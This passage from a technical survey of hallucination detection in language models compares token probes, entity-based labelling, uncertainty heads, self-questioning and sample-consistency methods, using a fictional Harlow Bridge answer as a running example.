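Each token's probability also depends on the preceding text, even if that text is wrong. After "The bridge therefore", a model may give "closed" a high probability whether or not the flood was the reason. Itkin cites a 2025 study by Snel and Oh that found this pattern on RAGTruth. Entropy detected the first token of an error fairly well, with an AUC near 0.8, but was close to chance on the tokens after it. A long false claim may therefore contain one high-entropy token followed by many low-entropy ones, or only low-entropy tokens if the model was confident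 from the start.

### How long annotated errors are

If nearly all errors were short, these weaknesses would matter little. Itkin analysed the marked errors in all 17,790 RAGTruth answers and found 13,277 unbroken spans, with a median length of 5 tokens and a mean of 9.4. Tokens here are whole words. The lengths were distributed as follows:

| Length of span | Share of spans |
|---|---|
| 1 word | 10.5% |
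| 2–5 words | 40.6% |
| 6–20 words | 39.8% |
| More than 20 words | 9.2% |

Half of the spans are therefore longer than a typical name or date. But a reader may need more or less text than the annotator marked to recognise the error. An annotator might underline only "therefore" in the Harlow answer, which would count as a one-word error even though the false claim connects two sentences. A long span might be an invented passage that a checker can reject one sentence at a time. So the share of errors that cross sentences could be higher or lower than 9.2%.

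Instructions to annotators can make the figures even less informative. Niu and colleagues asked people to mark the "specific spans" that contain hallucinated information, which encourages precision. Two annotators agreed on 91.8% of answers but only 78.8% of spans. Obeso and colleagues told their annotating model to extract the minimal span for each entity, so it is not surprising that 90% of the spans had 13 tokens or fewer.

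Even so, some relational errors required longer spans. One span in that collection attributes the failure to ratify a treaty to a named senator's opposition. The senator and the Senate are both real, so the annotating model had to mark the whole phrase to capture a possibly false connection between them.

Under Min and colleagues' rubric, human annotators mark the smallest span that contains an error, and mark two errors separately when correct text lies between them, even if the errors are logically related. This makes sense for training a detector to locate errors precisely, but it means that span lengths cannot show how common cross-sentence errors are. To measure that, annotators would have to record which sentences a reader must consider together to recognise each error.

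### The case for token scores

A token's score can still depend on much more than that token. When the model writes "closed", the hidden state can include information about the flood and the "therefore", and a probe could learn to raise its score when the connection is doubtful. The four weaknesses make this harder but not impossible.

Hidden states also contain at least as much information as the probabilities that simpler detectors use. Liang and colleagues write the calculation of the next-token probabilities from the final hidden state $h$ as

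$$\Pi(h) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h)\big)$$

where $W_U$ is a fixed table of weights and softmax turns the resulting numbers into probabilities. Anything a detector can compute from the probabilities it can also compute from $h$, but different hidden states can produce the same probabilities.

In practice, the benefit of adding hidden states to probability features varied by model. Liang and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether short answers were right. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, adding hidden states raised the AUC from 0.929 to 0.965 on PopQA, a set of factual questions, and from 0.884 to 0.908 on TriviaQA. For the other two models they tested, the gain was below 0.01 on both datasets. Hidden states helped most with confident errors, which probabilities tend to miss.

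The probes of Obeso and colleagues, trained only on factual text, also separated right from wrong maths solutions. But the most direct evidence for the objection comes from TokenHD, for which Min and colleagues trained models to mark errors in reasoning. The training data contain about 49,000 solutions, most of them with errors. To label the errors, four "critic" models read the finished solutions and copied out every passage with a calculation error, a logical flaw or incorrect reasoning. The critics often altered the wording slightly, so another model matched each passage to the original text, which raised the share of exact matches from 64% to 98%.

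Each token then gets a label between 0 and 1, which is a weighted average of the critics' marks:

$$\bar a_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\bar a_i^{(k)}, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k = 1$$

Here $\bar a_i^{(k)}$ is the share of critic $k$'s readings in which it marked token $i$. Min and colleagues chose the weights $w_k$ to match labels from stronger models on a small set of solutions. OpenAI's o4-mini got a weight of about 0.60 and GPT-4.1 about 0.30, so a token that only o4-mini marked, in every reading, would get a label of about 0.60. Training gives faulty tokens extra weight because they are rare. If 5% of tokens are faulty, missing one counts 19 times as much as an equally large mistake on a correct token.

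Across four maths benchmarks, this training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's token F1 on incorrect solutions from 0.46–0.49 to 0.64–0.69. F1 also didn't fall for longer solutions, averaging 0.61 below 500 tokens and 0.64 above 1,000. This may mean that token scores work for more than local slips, since otherwise one might expect them to get worse in longer arguments.

The detector's drop on programs is also weak evidence against token scores. The drop was largest on programs by Gemini 2.0 Flash, where the detector's F1 was 0.22 and 0.28 on two benchmarks. Adding code and Gemini solutions to the training data raised these scores to 0.68 and 0.57. The retrained detector still scored tokens, so most of the original drop must have come from the training data.

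The result is weaker evidence that long claims can be detected than it appears. The F1 combines wrong calculations with invalid inferences, so a detector could score well by finding mainly the calculations. A maths solution also contains most of what a reader needs to check it, whereas the reason for the Harlow closure is in an archive and can't be worked out from the answer.

Simple probes do worse on RAGTruth. Itkin scored every word using the hidden states of two of the models that wrote the answers. Linear probes reached AUCs of 0.54 and 0.57, and networks that also used word order reached about 0.63. For one of the models, Itkin tried all 32 layers separately and in combination, but this did not improve the results. The hidden states may still contain information about unsupported claims, since probes that judge whole answers do much better on RAGTruth. That information may be spread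 across too many positions for a classifier to recover it from individual words.

### Separating output, labels and evidence

These results come from detectors that differ in more than the length of text they score. They also learn from different labels, and they have access to different text and evidence:

| Detector | Output | Training labels | Available text and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes of Obeso and colleagues | A score per token | Entities and some longer phrases | The question and the answer so far |
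| TokenHD of Min and colleagues | A score per token | Faulty passages copied out by critics | The problem and the solution |
| Network of Itkin | A score per word | Spans marked by people | The source and the whole answer |
| Detector of Yamada and Arase | A verdict per word | Spans marked by people | The source and the whole answer |

The size of the unit that a detector flags may be the least serious limit. Min and colleagues asked a model to correct its own incorrect maths solutions in up to three attempts. It succeeded in 16.9% of cases without hints, 19.1% when the detector pointed to suspect paragraphs, and slightly more, 19.9%, when the detector pointed to suspect tokens. Exact marks from the reference labels raised the rate only to 20.3%.

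A detector learns which patterns to score from its training labels. A false "therefore" can be a useful training example if annotators mark it as an error. If they check only the flood, the pier and the two dates, every label in the passage will be 0, and the detector will learn that the passage is fine. Scoring longer stretches of text will not correct this unless the labels change too.

Detectors are also limited by the evidence available to them. The probes of Obeso and colleagues use the model's hidden states and no outside sources, so they can detect that Reid designed the bridge only if those states already contain some trace of that fact. Evidence alone is not enough, however. Yamada and Arase gave their detector the source, and it still misjudged most of the contradictory words.

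To catch the false "therefore", a detector needs the recorded reason for the closure, the sentences on both sides of the word, and training examples that falsely connect two true facts. It can still score individual tokens, because a high score on "therefore" would be enough to warn the reader.

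## What entity labels leave out

Obeso and colleagues labelled entities because an entity occupies specific tokens in the answer and a web search can check it. Rewriting the answer as a list of claims would have broken the link between each label and its tokens. They did not set out to collect training examples of false connections between true facts.

### How the annotator works

The annotator is Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. It receives the question and the finished answer, and looks for people, organisations, places, dates, events, quantities and citations. It copies out the text of each one, searches the web, and labels it "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". Because the annotator sometimes invents things too, a program then looks for the copied text in the answer and discards the label if there is no exact match. For example, the annotator might correct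 the size of an investment by Accel Partners in an answer that never mentioned the firm.

Two of Claude's instructions are hard to reconcile. Claude must copy the minimal span, such as "Sarah Chen" rather than "Dr. Sarah Chen from MIT", but count an entity as correct only if it is also right in the context of the sentence and the question. It therefore has to judge a relation, such as whether Chen works at MIT, and then label only one of the entities in that relation.

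Applied to the Harlow answer, with the archive record online, these rules would probably give the following labels:

| Text | Annotator's label | Training label |
|---|---|---|
| "Harlow Bridge" | Supported | 0 |
| "1931" | Not Supported | 1 |
| "Ruth Adler" | Not Supported | 1 |
| "April 1968" | Supported | 0 |
| "therefore" | None | 0 |
| "June" | Supported | 0 |
| "Bridges of this type cannot withstand floods" | None | 0 |

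Even for the two errors that the annotator catches, the label depends on its judgement. Obeso and colleagues told Claude to ignore small technicalities, so it might accept a year that is off by one. It might also look up Ruth Adler, find that she was real and worked on the bridge, and mark her name as supported.

If it does mark her name as wrong, the label will be hard for a probe to learn from. In "Ruth Adler designed it", the name comes before the verb, so the hidden state at "Adler" would be the same if the model had gone on to write "inspected it". Because that claim is true, the label would then be 0, and the same input can have opposite labels. "The designer was Ruth Adler" would not cause this problem, because the relation comes before the name.

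The word "therefore" lies outside every entity, so it is labeled correct, and training never rewards the probe for flagging it. The penalty for flagging it is small, however. A score of 0.8 on "therefore" would incur a penalty of 1.61, compared with 16.1 for the same score on a token in a supported entity. The penalty for "therefore" shrinks further as training shifts from single tokens to whole entities. Obeso and colleagues see the low weight as an advantage because it limits the harm when the annotator overlooks an error.

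### When the annotator marks more than an entity

Claude did not always mark the minimal span. Most of its spans were short, with a median of 5 tokens, but Obeso and colleagues found that many of the longer ones came from errors that it could not attribute to one entity. One such span is "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946".

They also published a random sample of 50 spans, both supported and unsupported. Most are names, dates, quantities or references. Four contain a verb, and only one of those gives a cause (a senator's opposition, for the failure to ratify a treaty). None of the 50 joins two sentences. The sample is small, but it suggests that the annotator sometimes captures a relation within a sentence and rarely, if ever, one between sentences.

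The probes also sometimes flagged more than entities. In an answer about a legal case, both the annotator and the probe flagged "at his residence in San Diego", a fabricated detail rather than just a name. The entity labels therefore do not strictly limit what a probe can detect, although they provide few examples of anything else.

### How accurate the labels are

To check the labels, a person searched the web for 50 randomly chosen entities without seeing Claude's verdicts, and agreed with Claude on 84%. With a sample this small, the true agreement rate could plausibly be from about 71% to 92%. The check also covers only text that Claude marked, so it cannot reveal errors that Claude did not mark.

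In a second test, Obeso and colleagues had a language model rewrite Wikipedia passages in a conversational style and then insert errors, such as wrong dates, wrong numbers and misattributed quotations. Claude caught 729 of the 904 inserted errors, or 80.6%. Whenever it marked a span that contained an inserted error, it labelled the span correctly. It missed the other 175 because it never marked the text they were in, even though dates and quantities were on its list of things to check.

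Claude also flagged 15.8% of the entities in unchanged text. At these rates, if 200 of 1,000 entities were wrong, Claude would flag 161 of the wrong ones and 126 correct ones, so 44% of the error labels would be false. That share would be lower in answers with more errors, but Obeso and colleagues suspect that facts from Wikipedia are easier to check than the content of real answers.

Some of the false alarms probably come from treating "Insufficient Information" as a hallucination. This fits the definition of an unsupported claim, since there is no evidence either way. But Obeso and colleagues told Claude to use the label for obscure details that it could not confirm. If the Harlow answer correctly named the foreman who repaired the pier but no web page mentioned him, his name would get the same training label as an invented one. A probe could then learn partly to recognise obscurity. The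 tests would not reveal this, because they use the same kind of label and would count flagging the foreman as correct.

Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2025) handled unclear cases differently in *MUCH*, a benchmark of short factual answers in four languages. They dropped their neutral label after finding that it caused most of the disagreements between annotators. They then kept only the 4,873 of 6,448 answers on which GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 agreed about every part. The remaining labels are cleaner, but the discarded quarter of the answers probably includes many of the hardest cases.

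The choice of annotating model seems to matter less than the instructions. When Obeso and colleagues used labels from Claude Opus 4 for 224 test answers, the AUC of their probes rose by only about 0.01. But both sets of labels cover entities, so their agreement does not show how many other errors they miss. Liang and Wang trained their neural probe on the same published labels, so it can miss the same errors, and its higher AUC is not evidence that it finds more false relations.

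### Entity labels from checked facts

Entity labels can also come from statements that someone has already checked as a whole. Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues built the HalluEntity dataset this way in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (2025). They started with 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, which other researchers had split into atomic facts and checked against Wikipedia. GPT-4o transferred the verdicts to the words of each biography, and Yeh and colleagues corrected the results by hand.

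One biography states that a man was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia. The date is right but the place is wrong, so "Ramos Mejia" gets the error label. Words that both facts share, such as "was born", and neutral words, such as "on", count as correct. If a false fact has no similar fact to compare it with, the most informative part of the sentence gets the error label and the rest counts as correct.

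Under these rules, the false claim that Adler designed the bridge would probably be recorded as an error in "Ruth Adler", and "designed" would count as correct. The fact-checkers would have judged the relation between Adler and the bridge, but the final label would not include that judgment.

Yeh and colleagues use "entity" more broadly than usual. Their dataset, HalluEntity, divides all of the text into units, including words like "he". It has 18,785 units, averaging 1.63 words, and 15% are errors. They used it to test five uncertainty scores: token probability, entropy, claim-conditioned probability, SAR and Focus. The last two take more account of context. SAR weights each token by how much the sentence's meaning changes without it. Focus scores only keywords and adds uncertainty from earlier tokens that the model attended to.

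With Llama-3-8B reading the biographies, and the threshold set to give the highest F1, the results were:

| Score | AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.57 | 18% | 74% |
| Entropy | 0.57 | 17% | 86% |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.57 | 15% | 100% |
| SAR | 0.67 | 26% | 51% |
| Focus | 0.78 | 38% | 66% |

Claim-conditioned probability has a precision of 15% and a recall of 100% here, the same as flagging every entity. The choice of threshold exaggerates the problem, because flagging almost everything maximises F1 when a score poorly separates errors from correct entities. But the AUCs do not depend on a threshold, and the first three are close to chance.

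Informative words tend to have low probabilities whether or not they are right. Many film titles could follow "he appeared in", so a correct title can have as low a probability as a wrong one. The models' confidence was also lowest at the start of a sentence, where only 9% of the first six words were hallucinated, and rose towards the end, where 36% of the last six words were. A detector based on token probability therefore tends to flag correct words early in a sentence and miss errors late in it.

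Focus, the best of the five scores, reduces the misses at the end by carrying uncertainty forward. It still flags correct names, such as the film *A Bronx Tale*. It also misses more errors than plain token probability does in verbs and adverbs, which often express relations. In these tests, open models scored ChatGPT's text, so the scores might work better on a model's own writing.

### Real entities in a false relation

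*QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) roughly estimates how many errors an entity check can miss. Its system, which does not use a probe, determines when a language model should stop writing and look something up. A small extraction model turns each new sentence into triplets, such as ("Ruth Adler", "designed", "Harlow Bridge"). The system then counts how often the two entities in a triplet occur within 1,000 tokens of each other in a training corpus of about 4 trillion tokens. If they never do, it retrieves documents and has the language model rewrite the sentence.

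The count ignores the relation between two entities because relations are worded in more ways ("employed by", "worked at") than names are. It is a strong warning sign if two entities never occur together, but entities that do occur together may be related differently from how the sentence says. Adler and the bridge would occur together in any account of the inspection, so the false statement about the design would pass the check.

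To measure this weakness, Min, Zhang and colleagues took 200 wrong answers from each of two sets of questions that require several facts. GPT-5.2 marked the hallucinated sentences, and the researchers checked which ones the system had caught:

| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated sentences | 183 | 202 |
| Caught | 95 (52%) | 95 (47%) |
| Missed | 88 | 107 |
| Missed because of a wrong relation | 60 (68% of misses) | 63 (59% of misses) |

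Wrong relations between entities that do occur together therefore account for most of the misses and almost a third of all the hallucinated sentences. A probe might miss fewer of them, since a hidden state can contain information about the relation. The figures measure how common such errors are among wrong answers to these questions, not how many a probe would miss.

Min, Zhang and colleagues also tried a simple check of the relation. If the two entities occur together, the system searches the corpus for the whole triplet as an exact phrase, and retrieves documents if it finds no match. The check raised the share of hallucinated sentences caught to 81% and 77%. Retrievals rose by 39% and 51%, and the share of questions answered correctly rose by about two percentage points.

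Part of the gain may come from flagging more sentences. An exact search would flag "Tomas Reid designed Harlow Bridge" if the claim appeared in every source as "the bridge was Reid's work". The analysis covers only hallucinated sentences, so it gives no false positive rate.

Neither version is suited to detecting a false "therefore". Min, Zhang and colleagues trained their extraction model to return nothing for conclusions such as "Thus, Kumbasaram came out first", because these add no new fact to look up. The model therefore misses the link that such a sentence claims between two facts.

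### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to mark longer spans. For the false "therefore", the annotator could mark everything from "In April 1968" to "that June". The label would then cover the whole false claim, but 14 of its 15 words report true events. If training treats all 15 words as errors, the probe is trained to flag true statements about the flood. If training requires only one high score per span, the probe can give that score to any word in the span, not necessarily "therefore".

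Longer spans are also harder to reproduce. When Huang and Lane had GPT-5-mini mark errors, its marks overlapped with 74.9% of the spans that people had marked. But the marks that were too long had 23 extra words on average, and those that were too short were missing 31. Part of this disagreement is about convention, because some of the datasets tend to use minimal spans and others broader ones.

Relation labels would let annotators mark much less text. *HalluVerse25* (2025) adopts three error types from an earlier dataset. Replacing the wrong entity with the right one fixes an entity error, a relation error lies in a word such as a verb or preposition, and a sentence-level error affects a large part of the statement. With the relation type, an annotator could mark "designed" instead of "Ruth Adler". Marking "therefore" would require extending that type to words that connect sentences. The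 mark would be precise, but the label would also need to record the two facts that "therefore" wrongly connects.

Such labels would also be harder to produce automatically. Abdaljalil and colleagues found that models detected entity errors most easily, then relation errors, then sentence-level errors, in every language and task tested. An automatic annotator would probably make most of its mistakes on the labels this remedy would add.

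A third remedy is to judge whole claims and then map the verdicts back onto tokens. *BALTO* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to train language models to hallucinate less. An evaluator model finds the checkable claims in an answer and compares each with a reference document. If a claim is unsupported, the evaluator marks the smallest part responsible, such as "11.4%" in "total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024". If it cannot isolate the faulty part, it marks the whole claim.

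The remaining words of an unsupported claim are labeled neutral, as is all text outside the claims, and neutral tokens do not affect this part of the training. A detector trained this way would at least not learn that unchecked text is correct. However, the marks vary in precision, because each might cover one number or an entire claim. Models trained with BALTO were more faithful to their sources than models trained with competing methods, beating the strongest by an average of 3.1 points. This suggests that the token labels are useful, but it does not measure how accurately they locate errors.

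Mapping claims back to tokens can also fail when a model has reworded the claims. Dentan and colleagues report that an earlier study could not match about 5% of its claims to the original tokens. To avoid this, they cut the original text into segments by rule, starting a new one at punctuation marks and common words such as "the", so that every segment corresponds to exact tokens. They call these segments claims, but an average answer has 24.5 tokens and about four segments. A typical segment is therefore hardly longer than one of Obeso and colleagues' entities, and many are only fragments of a statement.

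For the false "therefore", the methods would mark different amounts of text:

| Method | Marked text | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Entity labels | Nothing | 0 |
| Longer spans | Both sentences | 15 |
| Relation labels | "therefore" | 1 |
| Claim verdicts mapped back | "therefore", or both sentences if the evaluator cannot isolate it | 1 or 15 |
| Segments cut by rule | "The bridge therefore closed" | 4 |

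Mapping claim verdicts back onto tokens is the most promising of these, because the annotator considers the whole claim before deciding how much to mark.

Sometimes labeling a whole sentence loses no precision, because the error has no precise location within it. "Bridges of this type cannot withstand floods" wrongly extends the conclusion to other bridges, and the word "cannot" is also wrong, since workers repaired this bridge within weeks. An annotator would have to mark the whole sentence, and a reader would have to reconsider all of it.

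## Scoring whole claims with the model's own signals

A detector has to judge claims before it can map the verdicts back onto tokens. It can use the language model that wrote the answer to do this. The model's internal signals may differ between facts it learned and facts it made up. The model can also generate the answer again or answer questions about it. These methods need no search or reference document when they run, but they measure the model's confidence, which is only indirect evidence that a claim is true.

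### Uncertainty heads

An uncertainty head is a small neural network that attaches to a language model and gives each claim a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores meaning the claim is more likely to be wrong. *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) first uses another model to split the finished answer into atomic claims and match each claim to the tokens that express it. The tokens don't have to be adjacent. For the claim that flood damage closed the Harlow Bridge, they could include "flood damaged" in one sentence and "therefore closed" in the next.

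The head receives two groups of numbers for every token. The first consists of attention weights, which measure how strongly the model drew on each earlier token while processing the current one. The head uses the weights from every layer, but only for the last few tokens (between two and five worked best). The second group contains the log probabilities of the most likely next tokens. An encoder network combines these numbers across the whole answer, with a mark on the tokens that belong to the claim. The head then averages the encoder's outputs over the claim and classifies the result:

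$$U(c) = g\Big(\frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{i \in c} \mathbf{z}_i\Big)$$

Here $\mathbf{z}_i$ is the encoder's output vector for token $i$, $|c|$ is the number of tokens in claim $c$, and $g$ is a small classifier. Averaging these vectors is less likely to hide an error than averaging final token scores, because each $\mathbf{z}_i$ already reflects the surrounding text and training can adjust the encoder so that a false relation remains detectable in the average.

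To get training data, Shelmanov and colleagues had each language model answer thousands of requests, including 3,300 for biographies. GPT-4o split the answers into claims, reasoned about each one, and labelled it supported, unsupported or unknown. Labelling the biographies cost about $100 per model. Training changes only the head, so the language model's output stays the same.

The tests measure PR-AUC, the area under the curve of precision against recall. Guessing scores roughly the share of claims that are unsupported, so a value is only meaningful next to that baseline. These are the results for Mistral 7B on five of the eight topics, with a head trained only on biographies:

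| Topic | Guessing | Mean token entropy | Claim-conditioned probability | Uncertainty head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Movies | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Books | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Landmarks | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Events | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.37 |

What the head learned carries over to other topics and languages. A head for Gemma 2 9B, trained on English biographies, scored 0.54 on Chinese ones, compared with 0.44 for the best method without training. The head added about 5% to the time needed to write and score an answer, not counting claim extraction.

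Surprisingly, adding hidden states to the attention weights and probabilities lowered the head's PR-AUC on biographies from 0.64 to 0.59, because the head began to memorise its training examples within a few passes. Obeso and colleagues' probes use hidden states and work well, but their training answers cover many more subjects. The drop may therefore be due more to training on biographies alone than to hidden states.

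The labels limit what a head can learn. GPT-4o's verdicts are the standard in both training and testing, so a high score partly reflects agreement with GPT-4o. The "unknown" label is also meant for general claims whose truth GPT-4o could not meaningfully assess. "Bridges of this type cannot withstand floods" could easily get this label, and the head would then never be trained on it as an example of an error.

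### Why plain probabilities fail on claims

Uncertainty heads use token probabilities, but those probabilities alone are almost useless for some long answers. In *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation*, Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran a pilot study with Llama-3-8B on 200 LongFact prompts. The model split its own answers into claims, wrote Google queries for each claim, and judged whether the results supported it. It labeled 2,394 claims as factual and 223 as hallucinated, and the researchers compared the 223 with an equal number of factual claims.

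Qin and colleagues scored each claim by averaging token probability or entropy over all its tokens, its one, three or five most uncertain tokens, or its most uncertain 5%, 10% or 15%. They repeated the tests using only tokens related to entities. None of the scores reliably did better than guessing, which they attribute to uncertainty about wording.

With only 446 claims, labeled by an 8-billion-parameter model, the study could have missed a weak signal. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) found a very weak one on LongFact claims, where perplexity and maximum entropy had AUCs between 0.52 and 0.58 across five open models of 24 to 72 billion parameters. On biographies, the AUCs were between 0.58 and 0.67. Similarly, in the table above, entropy is well above guessing for biographies and barely above it for landmarks.

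These failures don't contradict the success of trained heads, because the methods that failed were fixed formulas. An average treats a low probability the same way whether it comes from a doubtful date or an unusual verb. A trained head can learn from labelled examples which low probabilities matter, and it also receives the attention weights as input. Qin and colleagues' later experiments support this explanation. A small network trained on the hidden states of the same Llama model separated factual from hallucinated LongFact claims fairly well, so the model contained information that the averages did not capture.

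### Asking the model about its own text

The most direct method is to ask the model whether it made something up. After the model answered a question, Obeso and colleagues quoted one sentence from the answer in the same conversation and asked the model to reply "Yes" or "No" to whether it contained a hallucination. On short TriviaQA answers, the two Llama models reached AUCs of 0.81 to 0.89. On sentences from long answers, the AUCs were only 0.58 to 0.68, and the 70B model did better than the 8B model. Fine-tuning the models on labelled sentences helped only marginally.

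The test used only sentences whose marked entities were all supported or all unsupported. This makes it easier in one way, because it leaves out sentences that mix true and false details. But the labels cover only entities, so a model that correctly flagged the false "therefore" in the Harlow answer would lose points.

Qin and colleagues had more success with single claims. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of factual claims and the share of hallucinated claims that a method classifies correctly. Guessing gives 50%. The results for Llama-3-8B were:

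| Method | LongFact | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the probability that the claim is correct | 53.4% | 56.3% |
| Compare the claim with 20 new answers | 69.1% | 71.9% |
| Ask "true or false" | 69.9% | 72.3% |
| Ask for reasoning, then "true or false" | 74.9% | 74.8% |
| Train a probe on hidden states | 74.4% | 77.0% |
| Fine-tune the model to answer "true or false" | 76.1% | 78.2% |
| RATE-FT | 79.6% | 80.9% |

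The last method, Rationale and Auxiliary Task Enhanced Fine-Tuning, adds explanations and a second task to ordinary fine-tuning. The training text gives each verdict before its explanation, so the finished detector can answer without writing the explanation. In the second task, the model answers a question about the fact in the claim. For "The Harlow Bridge opened in 1931", it would learn to reply "False" and to answer "1932" when asked for the opening year.

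Both additions help. On LongFact, balanced accuracy fell to 77.5% without the questions and to 77.9% without the explanations. Adding a similar amount of data to ordinary fine-tuning, as paraphrased claims, raised its balanced accuracy only from 76.1% to 76.8%, so the amount of data does not explain RATE-FT's gain. RATE-FT also improved on ordinary fine-tuning for three other models, including Llama-3.1-70B, where it reached 83.8%.

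It is unclear why fine-tuning helped here but hardly at all in Obeso and colleagues' test. One likely reason is that their test used a single "Yes" or "No" for a whole sentence, which may contain several claims, while Qin and colleagues asked about one claim at a time. The two studies also used different labels and prompts, and Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that adding explanations to their training data might have improved the result.

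Asking a model for a probability works less well than asking it for a verdict, because models tend to give high probabilities to claims they made up. Training can target this overconfidence. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) describes training a model to state a confidence between 0 and 1 for each claim as it writes, and to align that confidence with whether the claim is correct.

### Comparing several answers

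Like semantic entropy, some methods for whole claims look for disagreement among sampled answers. Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *FactSelfCheck*, compare the samples one fact at a time. A language model turns the answer into triples such as (Ruth Adler, designed, Harlow Bridge). It then extracts triples from the other sampled answers, using the same list of entities and relations so that the wording matches. The simplest score for a fact $f$ is the share of samples that lack it:

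$$\mathcal{H}(f) = 1 - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \mathbb{1}[f \in KG_s]$$

$S$ is the set of samples, $KG_s$ is the set of triples from sample $s$, and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the fact is in that set and 0 otherwise. If four of ten samples name Adler as the designer, the score is 0.6. A second version doesn't extract triples from the samples and instead uses a language model to check whether each sample's text supports the fact.

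Sawczyn and colleagues tested their method on 5,488 individual facts from biographies written by GPT-3. GPT-4o labelled the facts by comparing them with Wikipedia. The version that compares facts with text had a PR-AUC of 0.93, against 0.86 for SelfCheckGPT, an earlier method that scores whole sentences, and 0.66 for guessing. At finding wrong sentences, SelfCheckGPT was slightly better on the biographies (0.94 against 0.92). On a second, more varied dataset, the simple count of triples was slightly better than SelfCheckGPT (0.49 against 0.47).

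Flagging individual facts helps with repairs more than flagging whole sentences. When GPT-4o rewrote the biographies without any source, 23% of the resulting sentences were factual. A list of suspect sentences raised this to 25%, and a list of suspect facts raised it to 31%. Most sentences were still wrong, which is understandable because GPT-4o had to replace the errors from memory. The detection thresholds were chosen on the same biographies, so the gain might be smaller on new text.

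A triple can represent a false link between events as well as a false designer, if the extraction step produces such a triple. The score then depends on how the checker compares the claim with new answers. Suppose six of ten new answers say that the flood closed the Harlow Bridge and four say only that the bridge closed later. Counting the answers that entail the causal claim gives a score of 6 out of 10, while counting those that do not contradict it gives 10 out of 10 and hides the uncertainty. Claim-conditioned probability loses the difference between "therefore" and "later" in the same way.

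Evidence from newer models favours entailment. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, tested five models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on biographies and on questions about science and geography. They scored each claim $c$ by its average probability of following from $m$ new answers:

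$$\text{score}(c) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} p_{\text{entail}}(y_j, c)$$

where $y_j$ is the $j$th new answer. A high score here means that a claim is likely to be correct. Entailment beat non-contradiction for every model on both sets of questions. It has a cost, though, because silence counts against a claim. If the original answer correctly names the foreman who repaired the pier and the new answers leave him out, the true claim gets a low score.

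The best scores for claims had AUCs of 0.73 to 0.80 on biographies and 0.67 to 0.72 on science and geography. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons before it answers, was within those ranges at 0.76 and 0.67, so the method worked about as well on a stronger model. Scoring whole sentences was harder, with the best AUCs between 0.57 and 0.72. More elaborate methods, which build a graph linking claims to answers, beat simple entailment by at most 0.01. The models' stated confidence was less informative than either approach.

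Comparing answers is much slower than running an uncertainty head. With ten new answers and about 25 claims, the checker has to write the ten answers and make around 250 comparisons. Bouchard and colleagues found almost no benefit beyond five answers, and using only five would halve the work.

### When the model is consistently wrong

Comparing answers cannot reveal an error that the model repeats every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (*Too Consistent to Detect*, 2025) call this a self-consistent error. They asked models short trivia and science questions, and for each question they took the model's most likely answer and 15 samples. If that answer was wrong and all 15 samples meant the same thing, they counted the error as self-consistent.

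They then tested detectors separately on consistent and inconsistent errors, each mixed with correct answers. The ranges below are AUCs for four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on two sets of questions:

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Asking the model whether the answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe trained on the same set of questions | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
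| Probe trained on the other set of questions | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Same-set probe combined with a probe on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy fails on consistent errors almost by definition, because these errors were selected for their lack of variation across samples. The probes' results are more informative, because probes do not depend on samples and still did worse on consistent errors. The hidden states still contain some signal of these errors, but a weaker one. Shelmanov and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for uncertainty heads, which cannot help when training has made a model confident in misinformation.

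Larger models may not solve the problem. Within the Qwen and Llama families, inconsistent errors became much rarer as models grew, while the number of consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Consistent errors therefore made up a growing share of the errors. The largest model tested had 72 billion parameters and the questions had short answers, so the trend may not hold for the strongest current models or for long reports.

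A second model helps because different models tend to be consistently wrong about different things. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error. Running the answer through a second model worked best when that model was larger and from a different family, but this method cannot catch a misconception that both models share.

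Long answers, unlike short ones, can also be consistent because their later details follow from an early mistake. Fan and colleagues describe a model that gets a historical figure's profession wrong and then invents a career to match. Several samples contain much the same false story, but when the model is asked about the profession in a new conversation, its answers vary.

Their method, IUQ, uses this by turning each claim into up to three questions and having the model answer them without the original text. It then combines the agreement among full answers with how much the new replies contradict the claim and those before it. Across six models, IUQ raised the average AUC from 0.83 to 0.86 on biographies and from 0.72 to 0.74 on LongFact, compared with using agreement among full answers alone. For the Harlow answer, a question such as "Why did the bridge close?" could lead the model to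 mention the tunnel, which it had left out in favor of the story about the flood.

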